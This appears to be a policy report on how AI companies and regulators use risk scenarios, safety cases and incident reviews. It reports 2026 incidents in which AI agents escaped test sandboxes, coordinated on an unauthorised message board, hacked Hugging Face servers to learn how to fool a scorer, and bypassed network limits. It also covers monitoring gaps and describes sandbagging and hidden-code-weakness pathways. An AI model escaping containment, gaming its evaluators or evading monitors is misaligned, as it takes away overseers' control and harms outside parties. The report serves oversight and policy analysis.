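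The models made no significant difference to the main result. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core set of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). There were signs of a smaller benefit. The AI group had a higher success rate in four of the five individual tasks, including growing cells, where the difference (69% to 55%) was just short of statistical significance. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62 included both a moderate hindrance and a large benefit.

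The trial is much closer to the scenario than a written test is, and its result suggests that high scores on written tests overstate how much a model helps a beginner. A beginner has to know what to ask, recognise bad answers and carry out good ones by hand. But the trial can't show that the help was negligible. So few people finished in either group that the difference would have been statistically significant only if roughly 13 people in the AI group had finished, more than twice as many as in the other group. The trial could therefore easily have missed a doubling in the number of successful novices.

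The participants also had only a few weeks, and they were not trying to hurt anyone. A determined attacker might take months and get help from others. Most importantly, the models dated from mid-2025. Astra is more than a year newer, and the trial doesn't show how much it would help. OpenAI says that further laboratory studies may change its view of Astra's biological ability. Laboratory trials are slow and expensive, so a company could hardly run one for each release, but it could run one every year or so and use the results to estimate how much real help a given score on the written tests indicates.

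### Using the scenario list to argue for safety

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) stress that it has to be defensible and applies to a given context. A case for giving Astra to vetted security staff, for instance, wouldn't justify giving the same version to everyone.

The scenario list can supply the structure of a safety case. The main claim is that the model poses no unacceptable risk, which is how *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) defines "safe enough". Each scenario then gets its own claim explaining why it won't happen. The model may lack a necessary ability or have no tendency to behave that way, or safeguards may stop the harm in time. It is easy to forget to claim that the list covers enough of the risk, but without that claim a company could prove all the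 others and still have a dangerous model.

The argument is also hard to make because it has to hold for every pathway, not just most of them. Suppose a company lists ten pathways and is 95% confident that it has closed each one. If its possible errors are independent, it can be only about 60% confident that it has closed all ten.

Anthropic argues this way in its risk reports on misalignment. Its February 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.6 goes through pathways by which a misaligned model could contribute to a catastrophe. In one, the model holds back effort on safety research; in another, it plants hidden weaknesses in code; in a third, it runs copies of itself inside the company without permission. This is much more useful than a general assurance, because a reader who doubts the conclusion can find the pathway they doubt and look at the evidence about it.

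METR, one of the organisations that now assess OpenAI's safeguards, took up that opportunity with a later Anthropic report. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. In October, METR published its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause such harm. It gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". It also wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one.

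The distinction matters because each more capable model weakens an argument from limited capability, until it no longer holds. A company that has relied on it must then quickly find good evidence about safeguards or the model's behaviour. OpenAI could no longer use the argument for Astra and cyberattacks, which is why so much of its system card is about refusals, monitoring and access.

METR also saw examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, and these led it to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Astra's system card may also give too favorable a picture, since OpenAI left out details that could help attackers. Companies have good reasons for such omissions, but the omissions make a published safety case worth much more if somebody independent has read the full version.

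### OpenAI's guidelines for safety cases

On September 28, OpenAI published its own guidelines for safety cases, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. The company argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for doing well. Ideally, this documentation would be a full safety case, which OpenAI called an "aspirational north star." It acknowledged that matching the rigor of safety cases in aviation or nuclear power would be hard, because each new level of AI ability brings new complexity.

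The guidelines cover technical safeguards, operations and the investigation of misalignment incidents. The technical safeguards concern alignment, containment and monitoring, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. For alignment, developers should avoid rewarding a model for cheating, for example by having people and AI agents check the training tasks for loopholes. They should also measure how often the model recognises that it is being tested, and stop if this exceeds a set limit. For containment, they should have their own models attack the systems meant to contain them. For monitoring, they should watch training runs live for misaligned actions. Developers should also keep records that nobody can alter, so that they can investigate incidents reliably. The guidelines don't cover the use of a finished model, inside the company or by the public.

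OpenAI's proposals for who decides on training runs are stricter than its rules for releases. According to *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家, several senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, would review each safety case, and any of them could veto the training run. The leaders in charge of the run would answer for the safety case and for the response to any incident, and this would count in their performance reviews. If nobody acknowledged a high-priority alert in time, the run would pause automatically. For a release, by contrast, the chief executive can go ahead even if the Safety Advisory Group objects.

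A veto helps only if its holder is willing to use it, and everyone who would hold one works for OpenAI. The company says it has begun implementing the proposals and is working on a framework to formalize them. Until that framework is finished, the proposals are closer to advice than rules. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the commentator thezvi doubted that the measures would be enough but thought that fully implementing them would put AI companies "miles ahead" of where they were.

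At about the same time, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, told The Wall Street Journal that the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done. She said it also continued tasks without asking permission and sometimes used outside tools when this might be unsafe. These were failures in alignment tests, and Jain didn't say that the model had crossed a capability threshold. Sam Altman called the decision a normal part of business, because the model would not have been good for users. The case shows that a bad test result can stop a release at OpenAI, at least when the fault would also annoy customers. It is less clear whether the company would hold back a model that customers would like and only its threat modelers considered dangerous.

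In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) announced that a model now needs one safety review before it moves from research to internal use and another before public release. OpenAI says its stricter requirements are slowing down releases. The post also says that the company's decisions "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group. The word "may" is surprisingly weak, since the 2025 framework makes the group responsible for assessing the safeguards.

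### If a rival is less careful

OpenAI's 2025 framework also allows the company to lower its safeguard requirements in an area where another developer has released a model with High or Critical capability and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, sharing information to support that claim.

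There is a reasonable argument for this. If anyone can get dangerous help from a rival's unprotected model, OpenAI prevents little harm by refusing the same help, and its refusals still get in the way of people with good reasons to ask. For example, a security team that can't use Astra to find flaws in its own systems is worse off if attackers are already using a similar model.

Critics saw the clause as a response to commercial pressure. An April 2025 news report, *openai says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025), reported it alongside accusations that OpenAI was lowering its safety standards to release models faster and was late in publishing its safety tests. A week earlier, 12 former employees had argued in a court filing that the company's planned restructuring would encourage it to cut more corners.

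The conditions are also looser than they sound. If a rival has no safeguards, OpenAI could remain more protective with quite weak ones. The condition about overall risk depends on the baseline used. Suppose a rival's release raises the yearly chance of some attack from 1% to 5%, and weaker safeguards at OpenAI would raise it to 5.5%. Measured from 5%, that is a 10% increase, which OpenAI might not consider meaningful. But the extra half a percentage point equals half of the original risk. If a third company then reasoned the same way from 5.5%, the risk would creep up further.

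OpenAI can take rivals into account without using the clause. Whenever the Safety Advisory Group judges whether safeguards are sufficient, it considers the baseline risk from other companies' models and public evidence of those companies' safeguards. The framework doesn't require OpenAI to announce how much this affected a decision.

The requirement for rigorous confirmation may be the most restrictive part, because companies keep the details of their safeguards secret. METR changed its opinion of Anthropic's monitoring after seeing unpublished examples, and OpenAI would not normally have that kind of access to a competitor. OpenAI could confirm that a rival had released a model with no safeguards, for instance by downloading it. But most of its main rivals have safeguards of uncertain quality, and OpenAI would find it much harder to show that these weren't comparable to its own.

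## Where scenarios fit in risk-management standards and law

Engineers had standard procedures for managing risk long before frontier AI models existed. Standards bodies have adapted these procedures for AI, and the European Union now has a version for the largest AI companies. In all of them, an early step is to describe how harm could happen, but the later steps determine whether anyone acts on that description.

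### The standard sequence

ISO 31000 is the International Organization for Standardization's general risk-management standard. An organisation that follows it first decides what it is assessing and how much risk it will accept. It then identifies its risks, analyses how likely and how serious they are, evaluates them against its limits, and treats the ones that are too large, usually by reducing them. It monitors the results throughout and returns to earlier steps when something changes.

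The AI Risk Management Framework (2023), a voluntary guide from the US standards agency NIST, divides the work into four functions. Under "Map", staff work out how people will use an AI system and what could go wrong. Under "Measure", they test the system and track its risks. Under "Manage", they decide which risks to deal with and how. "Govern" covers responsibilities, policies and culture, and applies to all the other three. The two schemes match only roughly, as the table shows for Meta's fraud scenario.

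| ISO 31000 | NIST | In the fraud scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Set scope and criteria | Govern, Map | Decide that the company covers fraud, and how large a loss is unacceptable |
| Identify | Map | Work out how a scam centre could use the model |
| Analyse | Map, Measure | Test whether the model can run accounts and move money, and estimate the loss |
| Evaluate | Manage | Compare the estimate with the limit |
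| Treat | Manage | Add identity checks, monitoring or limits on access |
| Monitor | Measure, Manage | Watch for new kinds of scam and update the scenario |

Scenario mapping covers the risk identification step and part of the risk analysis. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026), a paper hosted by Oxford University, places scenario analysis in both steps. It helps a team find the consequences of a failure, then set out the chain of events in a risk model. But scenarios don't show how good the AI model is at laundering money or how many criminals would try, so the team has to get those answers from tests, crime data and experts.

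A scenario also cannot establish how much risk is too much. British nuclear regulators treat an annual risk of death above 1 in 10,000 for each plant as unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. Engineers can compare their risk estimates with those limits. AI companies mostly use capability thresholds instead, which Ziosi and colleagues describe as a proxy for risk that often neglects outside factors, such as who the attackers are. Even if the companies set numerical risk limits, their risk estimates would often be too rough to compare with them.

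The standards also fit frontier models rather badly. Most of the AI-specific ones date from when AI systems had narrow purposes, and they rely on a statement of what the system is for. A team assessing software that reads X-rays can list the ways it might misread one, but there is no such starting point for a general-purpose model, which makes the search for scenarios harder and more important.

### The EU Code of Practice

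The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", meaning large-scale harms specific to such models. The Act gives little detail on how to do this, so in July 2025 the European Commission published a voluntary Code of Practice. According to CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, companies that follow the Code get a "presumption of conformity", meaning regulators assume they are complying with the Act. This reduces their paperwork and legal uncertainty.

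The Code's safety chapter sets out the standard sequence as numbered measures. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, reproduces the text on its web page *Safety & Security Chapter*. Under Measure 2.1, a company lists possible risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. It has to consider serious incidents and near misses, then decide which risks its model poses. Whatever it finds, it must also include four named risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation.

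The scenario requirement, Measure 2.2, is a single sentence. The company must develop "appropriate" scenarios for each risk, and their number and level of detail must also be appropriate. The glossary defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for the purpose, and a scenario as one in which a systemic risk "might materialise". Under this rule, one company could argue that a paragraph on each of the four named risks was enough, while another could write fifty detailed pathways.

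There is a reasonable case for not fixing the number of scenarios. If the Code required ten per risk, companies could submit ten slightly different phishing attacks, and the right number probably differs between cyber offence and loss of control. But the drafters could have asked each company to explain why it stopped adding scenarios when it did. Regulators could then at least have questioned that reasoning, which would be useful because the people who write a list are poor judges of what it leaves out.

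The Code is stricter about what companies do with their scenarios. Measure 3.3 requires them to build risk models on the scenarios using at least state-of-the-art methods, which the glossary defines as going beyond best practice. This is slightly odd, because a company could apply a very sophisticated method to a badly chosen scenario. Measure 3.4 then requires an estimate of each risk's probability and severity, though the estimate can be a single word such as "moderate".

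Under Measure 4.1, companies set out in advance how they will decide whether a risk is acceptable. They define measurable risk tiers based mainly on what a model can do, including at least one the model hasn't reached, and add a safety margin for errors in their tests and safeguards. Measure 4.2 allows a company to proceed only if it finds the risks acceptable. Otherwise it must restrict or withhold the model, add safeguards and repeat the assessment. Companies choose their own limits, but CSET thinks setting them in advance stops a company from changing how much risk it accepts just before a release. A company can still revise its framework but must record how and why.

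The Code requires tiers for the four named risks, including harmful manipulation. For other risks, companies can use different criteria if tiers are unsuitable. OpenAI's public Frontier Governance Framework has neither tiers nor a risk estimate for manipulation. The version OpenAI gives regulators may contain more, but if it doesn't, the company appears to fall short of Measures 3.4 and 4.1.

### Signatures and enforcement

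Soares (2026) reports in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI have signed the Code. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, but the Act still applies to it, so it must show compliance another way.

The Commission gained the power to punish violations of these rules on August 2, 2026. Since then, its AI Office has been able to demand documents, evaluate models and order changes, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The maximum fine is 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also restrict access to a model, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026).

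The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* lists the safety topics as security, independent evaluation and the monitoring of models already on the market. The published descriptions of the requests don't mention scenarios. The listed topics are sensible places to start, because a regulator can check fairly easily whether a company has hired outside evaluators, while it is much harder to check whether the company's scenarios are any good.

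Marginal-risk clauses let a company judge its model against what rivals have already released. The AI Office told signatories that they may use these clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with strict evidence, according to *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle*, a German report on a July meeting. OpenAI's provision for lowering its safeguards when a competitor is less careful is one such clause, so the company may find it harder to use in Europe.

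The first real test may come from the summer's incidents, in which models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of test environments. On December 4, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies, possibly that month. The Commission confirmed only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. If the Commission takes that view, it will presumably ask which scenarios the companies had considered.

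It isn't clear that the law reaches that far. The Act exempts some research, and Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that lawyers dispute how it applies to these cases. The Code has a similar weakness, because a model can escape from a laboratory long before it goes on the market. The Code requires the full assessment, including scenarios, before a company puts a model on the market and after certain later changes. For a model still in development, lighter tests at set points may be enough unless the results show a need for more.

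### Three American state laws

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models that a company uses only internally. It requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. The state can fine a company up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, but *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) notes that what counts as a violation is still legally unclear. Because a vague promise is harder to break than a precise one, the fines could encourage companies to commit to less in their frameworks.

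New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It will also require large developers to publish frameworks and to report critical incidents within 72 hours, as The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026) explains. A first violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million. The EU Code's reporting deadline depends on the harm: two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, and 15 days for serious damage to property.

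Illinois's SB 315, which takes effect at the same time as New York's law, is the first state law to require yearly independent audits. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026), these begin in 2028. An auditor could check whether a company updates its threat models as promised. But if auditors check only whether a company has followed its own framework, a company whose framework promises little work on scenarios could pass without doing more.

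SB 53 doesn't explicitly require scenarios, and neither of the other two laws appears to. Under the California law, a company must describe how it sets its thresholds, assesses its models and applies safeguards. The law's definition of catastrophic risk names some kinds of event, including expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction and a model that evades its developer's control. A company could hardly test for these without imagining how they might happen, but it doesn't have to write the sequence down. The EU Code is the only voluntary set of rules among the four, and the only one that clearly treats scenarios as a separate piece of work.

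### How the companies score

Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI compared the published frameworks of twelve companies with practice in older industries. They scored each framework from 0% (no mention) to 100% on 65 weighted criteria covering risk identification, analysis and evaluation, treatment, and governance. Two researchers assigned the scores and two more checked them for consistency. The table gives the results for the five companies with the most capable models, along with two figures for all twelve. The "best of all" row shows what a company would score if it adopted the strongest provision among the twelve frameworks for each criterion.

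| Company | Overall | Identification | Analysis and evaluation | Treatment | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% |
| Meta | 21% | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% |
| xAI | 16% | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% |
| Median of twelve | 18% | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% |
| Best of all | 54% | 47% | 39% | 54% | 75% |

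Risk modelling, the criterion closest to scenario mapping, falls under identification. Meta, the company that refused to sign the EU Code, scored highest on it with 41%, for publishing a threat scenario for each catastrophic outcome. xAI came next with 31%, for setting out five steps towards a biological or chemical weapon. The other companies scored between 4% and 29%.

xAI's scores show how little a scenario achieves alone. It was second for risk modelling and last of all twelve for treatment, partly because it said almost nothing about how it would stop anyone from stealing its models. A reader of its framework could learn how a disaster might happen but not much about what xAI would do to prevent it.

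The companies had similar gaps. None scored above 10% for committing to look for new categories of risk. OpenAI's 2023 framework did include such a commitment, the "unknown unknowns" workstream, but SaferAI scored a later version. No company published the probability or severity of its scenarios, or clearly promised to use red-teaming results to update them. Every company scored below 25% for defining how much risk it would tolerate.

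These scores measure what companies have written. Companies may have good practices they haven't published, or may not keep their commitments. xAI, for example, released Grok 4 without a model card after committing to share evaluation results. SaferAI also has a stake in the results. One of the raters is the lead author of the proposal the criteria come from, and SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, the Emirati company that came third. AI Lab Watch, another rating project, looked at a wider range of evidence and gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%, whereas SaferAI scored Meta slightly higher than Google DeepMind. Anthropic and Meta have since replaced the documents that SaferAI scored.

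The "best of all" figures are probably the most useful result, because they distinguish practices that companies haven't adopted from those nobody has worked out. A company could reach 75% in governance by copying others, but only 39% in analysis and evaluation, which suggests that the methods for that work are missing.

Ziosi and colleagues describe many of those missing methods. Companies focus more on what a model can do than on how people get access to it and which tools it can use. A model that is good at laundering money is far more dangerous once someone connects it to a thousand bank accounts, and a scenario that lists only abilities would leave out that difference. Incident databases are less useful than they could be because people tend to report the events that attract publicity.

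How to combine the risks from separate scenarios is another open problem. If a company accepts any scenario with less than a 2% chance of happening in a year, it would accept eight independent scenarios at 1% each, even though the chance that at least one happens is about 7.7% (1 − 0.99⁸). The EU Code requires companies to judge the overall risk as well as each separate one, but Ziosi and colleagues find that company frameworks often don't include a method for doing this. They deliberately propose no solutions, so their paper is more useful as a list of research topics than as guidance for a company about to release a model.

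### Scrutiny and secrecy

SaferAI rewards companies for publishing detail, but some of that detail is dangerous. A full account of how a novice could make a virus, including the steps where novices usually fail, would help the people the company wants to stop. A precise description of a monitoring system would help an attacker avoid it.

Keeping scenarios private has drawbacks too. Outsiders can't notice that a scenario is missing from a list they never see, and they can't tell whether a company has done careful work and hidden it or has done very little.

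How much detail a company should publish depends on the scenario. In the fraud scenario, many of the people who could stop the crime work at banks and social-media platforms. If Meta told them that a model might recruit strangers to lend out their accounts, they could start looking for it, and most scam centres have probably thought of it already. Biology is different because few people can use the details to defend themselves, and one attacker might be enough to cause a catastrophe. A company could still publish the outcome, the kind of attacker, the abilities it tests for and the number of pathways it has considered, and leave out the steps.

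The EU Code deals with the problem by having two versions, one for the regulator and one for the public. Companies must give the AI Office their full framework within five business days of approving it, and a full report on each model by the time they release it. The report includes the results of their risk modelling, and they may redact parts only where national-security law requires it. They must publish a summary only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce the risks. CSET regrets how little companies have to publish. California lets companies redact what they publish to protect trade secrets or public safety, but they must describe and justify the redactions as far as they can and keep the full text for five years.

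Giving regulators unredacted access is the best available option for the most dangerous scenarios. Seeing the full version can matter, as it did in METR's review of Anthropic. However, the national-security exception could require American companies to withhold parts of the weapons scenarios, where outside checking is most valuable.

Companies can also show the full version to independent assessors, but Ziosi and colleagues find little agreement on how to do this. Assessors who can only send a model questions and read its answers tend to miss risks, while deeper access increases the risk of theft or leaks. One proposal is a secure facility where assessors can examine a model without taking anything away. Who should pay assessors is also unsettled. In many early audits, the company chose the assessor, set the scope and could sometimes block publication of the results.

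A regulator with full access also needs staff who can use it. When the Code came out, the experts who led the drafting of its safety chapter wrote that the AI Office's safety unit should grow to 100 staff. They warned that nobody there had the job of following the frontier of AI development and thinking about what it meant for the Office's work. Without such people, the AI Office could check that a company had submitted scenarios but would struggle to tell which were missing.

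Even good staff can read only what companies send them. In November 2026 Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said that the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about their incidents because it lacked an overall picture. She told journalists that the Commission had received incident reports but had sometimes learned of cases from the press. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that she also said the companies didn't always know what their AI agents were doing.

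## What the incidents of 2026 show about the scenario lists

In the summer of 2026, models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta broke into other organisations' computer systems during their developers' tests. The known damage was far below any company's definition of a catastrophe. But the models had carried out the early steps of a loss-of-control scenario, so outsiders can compare each company's planning with what happened. They can check whether the company had listed the scenario, whether it judged the likelihood well, whether safeguards followed, and whether anyone acted on warnings when they came.

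### The Hugging Face break-in

In July, OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could hack. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers already used. The other, which did most of the damage, was a research model that OpenAI had trained to be very persistent and never intended to release. OpenAI had switched off its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability and relied on a sealed test environment to contain them.

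The models ran as agents, with each copy using software tools to work through a task by itself. Some agents escaped the environment, and between July 11 and 13 they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 26, these agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

The same day, two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit, published their own review, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). They found that about 1,200 agents had joined an unauthorised message board, although OpenAI meant to keep them isolated from one another. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week, and about 700 of them took part in the attack.

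The two reports differ on the agents' motive. OpenAI describes agents that looked for the answers to their test. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents had already worked out how to produce the answers, and attacked Hugging Face mostly to learn how the automatic scorer worked. The agents believed the scorer would check their method, and they wanted to fool it. Anyone revising the scenario needs to know which account is right, because if the second is, locking the answers away wouldn't have stopped the agents.

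### A listed danger that OpenAI thought was further off

OpenAI's 2025 framework listed this scenario, warning of a model that could get past the company's sandboxes and monitors. OpenAI was much less successful at judging when this might happen. According to chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, as relayed by Constantin, the company wasn't monitoring the model that escaped because it had underestimated the model's capabilities.

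OpenAI explained in August that its monitoring had focused on the work it considered riskiest, which was its main training runs and the use of frontier models inside the company. It had not covered all training and other runs in which models used tools. Prioritizing this way is normal when resources are limited, but the monitoring is then only as good as the risk ranking behind it. A test that deliberately removes a model's other safeguards should probably have ranked near the top.

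The framework's thresholds didn't help much either. OpenAI tied its requirement to minimise risks during development to the Critical threshold, but it had rated GPT-5.6 Sol only High for cybersecurity, as it noted when it first raised the alarm about Astra. Yet its technical report describes agents that found new vulnerabilities and successfully attacked "hardened production environments" without human direction, which sounds a lot like the definition of Critical. The lower rating may be partly because OpenAI rates models, whereas here hundreds of agents worked together. Wijk and colleagues found that the group reached milestones no agent could have reached alone, which a threshold based on tests of single agents could miss.

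OpenAI attributes the incident to a "rare and unexpected confluence of events": impossible test tasks, very persistent models, and messages between agents. This explanation is not very convincing, because OpenAI's own timeline shows all three coming together in training runs in May. The impossible tasks weren't rare. The hacking test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

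The number of agents also matters, because behaviour that testers would almost never see in a small trial becomes likely in a large one. Wijk and colleagues say OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. Suppose only one agent in 10,000 would start a message board. With 20,000 agents, the chance that at least one does so is about 86% (1 − 0.9999²⁰⁰⁰⁰), and after that the others only have to find it.

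Outside evidence was also available. In May, METR had published a report on 44 incidents in which agents from major developers deliberately acted against their users' intentions, in some cases by escaping from sandboxes, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Anyone estimating the chance of an escape in June could have started from that report.

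The framework's passage on sandboxes described the danger but not how it could arise. The investigation later explained much of this. When their proper tools failed during training, models found unintended ways to finish the task, and training sometimes rewarded them for it. The habit grew stronger over the run. A scenario that included these steps would have suggested some fairly simple safeguards, such as removing impossible tasks and checking whether models were earning rewards by breaking the rules.

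### Warnings from May to July

OpenAI had several chances to intervene before the attack, and its technical report sets them out.

| Date | What staff noticed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Around May 26 | An internal team saw an agent using a message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | Training and testing continued |
| June 27 | A security alert led responders to a hacking test in which agents were passing messages and probing the network | On-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
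| July 5 | An internal service had crashed, and responders found signs that an intruder had taken control of it | OpenAI took it offline, fixed the known flaws and resumed hacking tests on July 7 |
| July 19 | Another alert revealed unusual activity in OpenAI's own systems | OpenAI stopped the tests and, a day later, found the link to Hugging Face |

Agents were back on the internet on July 8, a day after the tests resumed. OpenAI concedes that some of these signals "could have triggered an earlier response". It also says the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board or understand its significance in early July, although responders had traced it on June 27.

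A different incident in May went better. An internal model was supposed to write a mathematical proof, and a researcher told it twice to do the work itself. It tried to get another team's work anyway and published the researcher's access key in the process. Infobae's *OpenAI frenó el entrenamiento de sus modelos más avanzados tras un escape* (2026) reports that the researcher told the security team, which immediately disabled the keys of those involved and then, as a precaution, the keys of all OpenAI staff. The model was out of use for two weeks.

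One likely reason for the difference is that a leaked key is a familiar emergency with a known response, while agents leaving each other notes didn't look like any emergency that staff had a procedure for. OpenAI similarly says that such behaviour does not always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident. This supports writing scenarios, provided that the people on call have read them. A page describing how isolated agents might start to cooperate, with an instruction to stop the run if they did, could have changed the decision on June 27.

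The outside review can't establish why nobody stopped the tests, because it focused on July 7 to 13 and excluded OpenAI's own investigation process and the earlier training incidents. The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* points out that OpenAI set those terms. The reviewers took no payment apart from free use of OpenAI's models. They stand by their conclusions, but wrote that not wanting to discourage companies from inviting outsiders had affected some of their judgement calls in editing.

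### Anthropic's models and the simulation that wasn't

Between July 30 and September 9, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a setup error had left the tests connected to the internet. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic judged that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt to hide what they had done.

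The whole test depended on the assumption that its environment was sealed, and that assumption was wrong. Telling a model that nothing is real does no harm in a sealed environment and may give a better measurement of its abilities, but in an unsealed one it gives the model a reason to ignore the people it might hurt. Testers may also have hoped that a model would stop once it saw signs that a system was real, but these models didn't.

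Meta's list includes a model that behaves differently in tests than in use, and the usual worry is that such a model behaves well only while someone is watching. Anthropic's models instead did harm during tests, while following instructions that would have been acceptable in an actual simulation. A monitor for deception would have had little to detect.

It is hard to say whether Anthropic had listed a scenario like this one, in which a model attacks strangers because it takes them for part of an exercise. Its February risk report covered pathways such as hidden weaknesses in code, which are a different case. The likelihood of this kind of mistaken attack was easier to judge, since people who set up many tests will sometimes set one up wrongly. Anthropic's first disclosure came nine days after OpenAI's, which suggests that it found the problem partly because OpenAI's incident had prompted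 it to look.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that Meta also said its models had hacked real systems during testing. Three companies had the same kind of failure within weeks, probably because they shared a belief. They had all treated capability tests as a way to discover danger and paid too little attention to the harm the tests themselves could cause.

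### How an incident changes a list

An incident can improve a scenario list only if somebody records it. Near misses are the most likely to go unrecorded because nobody outside the company complains. METR wants companies to log all incidents and near misses systematically and to have independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones. Investigators would ask which safeguards were active, how the agent's reasoning developed, whether the agent would have gone further in other circumstances, and what in its training led to the behaviour.

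Preparedness staff can then revise the scenario's probability. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a team is 90% sure its models have a 1% yearly chance of escaping from a test, and 10% sure the chance is 50%. Its overall estimate is 5.9%. If a model then escapes, the probability that the 50% figure is right rises from 10% to about 85%, and the estimate for the following year rises to about 43%. The team should change its plans after this single near miss, but it would have had no reason to revise its estimate if it had been certain of the 1% figure.

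The steps in the scenario may change as well. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI concluded that organisations should stop assuming that a sophisticated cyberattack needs constant human direction or is limited by human attackers' attention. It expects criminals to build groups of agents for such attacks, so an accident in its own laboratory has changed the misuse scenarios too. OpenAI also turned the incident into a test of how often a model attacks systems outside its task. In early results, the instructions and software used in its commercial coding product could cut that rate more than 100-fold. This is encouraging for customers, but researchers will still need to run models without these protections to measure what the models can do.

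Many incidents may never get a thorough review. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November, and that the state's attorney general said the Hugging Face incident was one of 80 showing a "loss of control". This is an allegation, and the state may be counting some minor events. But very few incidents have had a public review nearly as careful as the one Hugging Face received.

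The outside assessors OpenAI announced that month could help if they hear about problems. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees, and none could read the company's internal messages. One of them, Apollo Research, has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee the company hasn't already approved. OpenAI says that assessors can ask to speak to others and that it expects to deepen the arrangement. The restriction matters because the people who knew about the message board in May were an internal team that no outsider would have known to ask for.

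### A second test in September

After the incident, OpenAI paused some training, extended its monitoring and rebuilt much of its research environment. It put high-risk work behind two independent layers of network isolation and began using its own models to look for weaknesses. It also started to define which kinds of behaviour staff must escalate and who can order a shutdown. The company believes its new monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. However, an alert had reached staff two weeks before the break-in, and they let the test continue.

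On September 20, another research model got past its network restrictions and sent questions to an outside chatbot. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that OpenAI's safety case had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The first assumption was wrong, but the monitoring system did flag the behaviour within 12 minutes, and a human reviewer confirmed the alert three minutes later.

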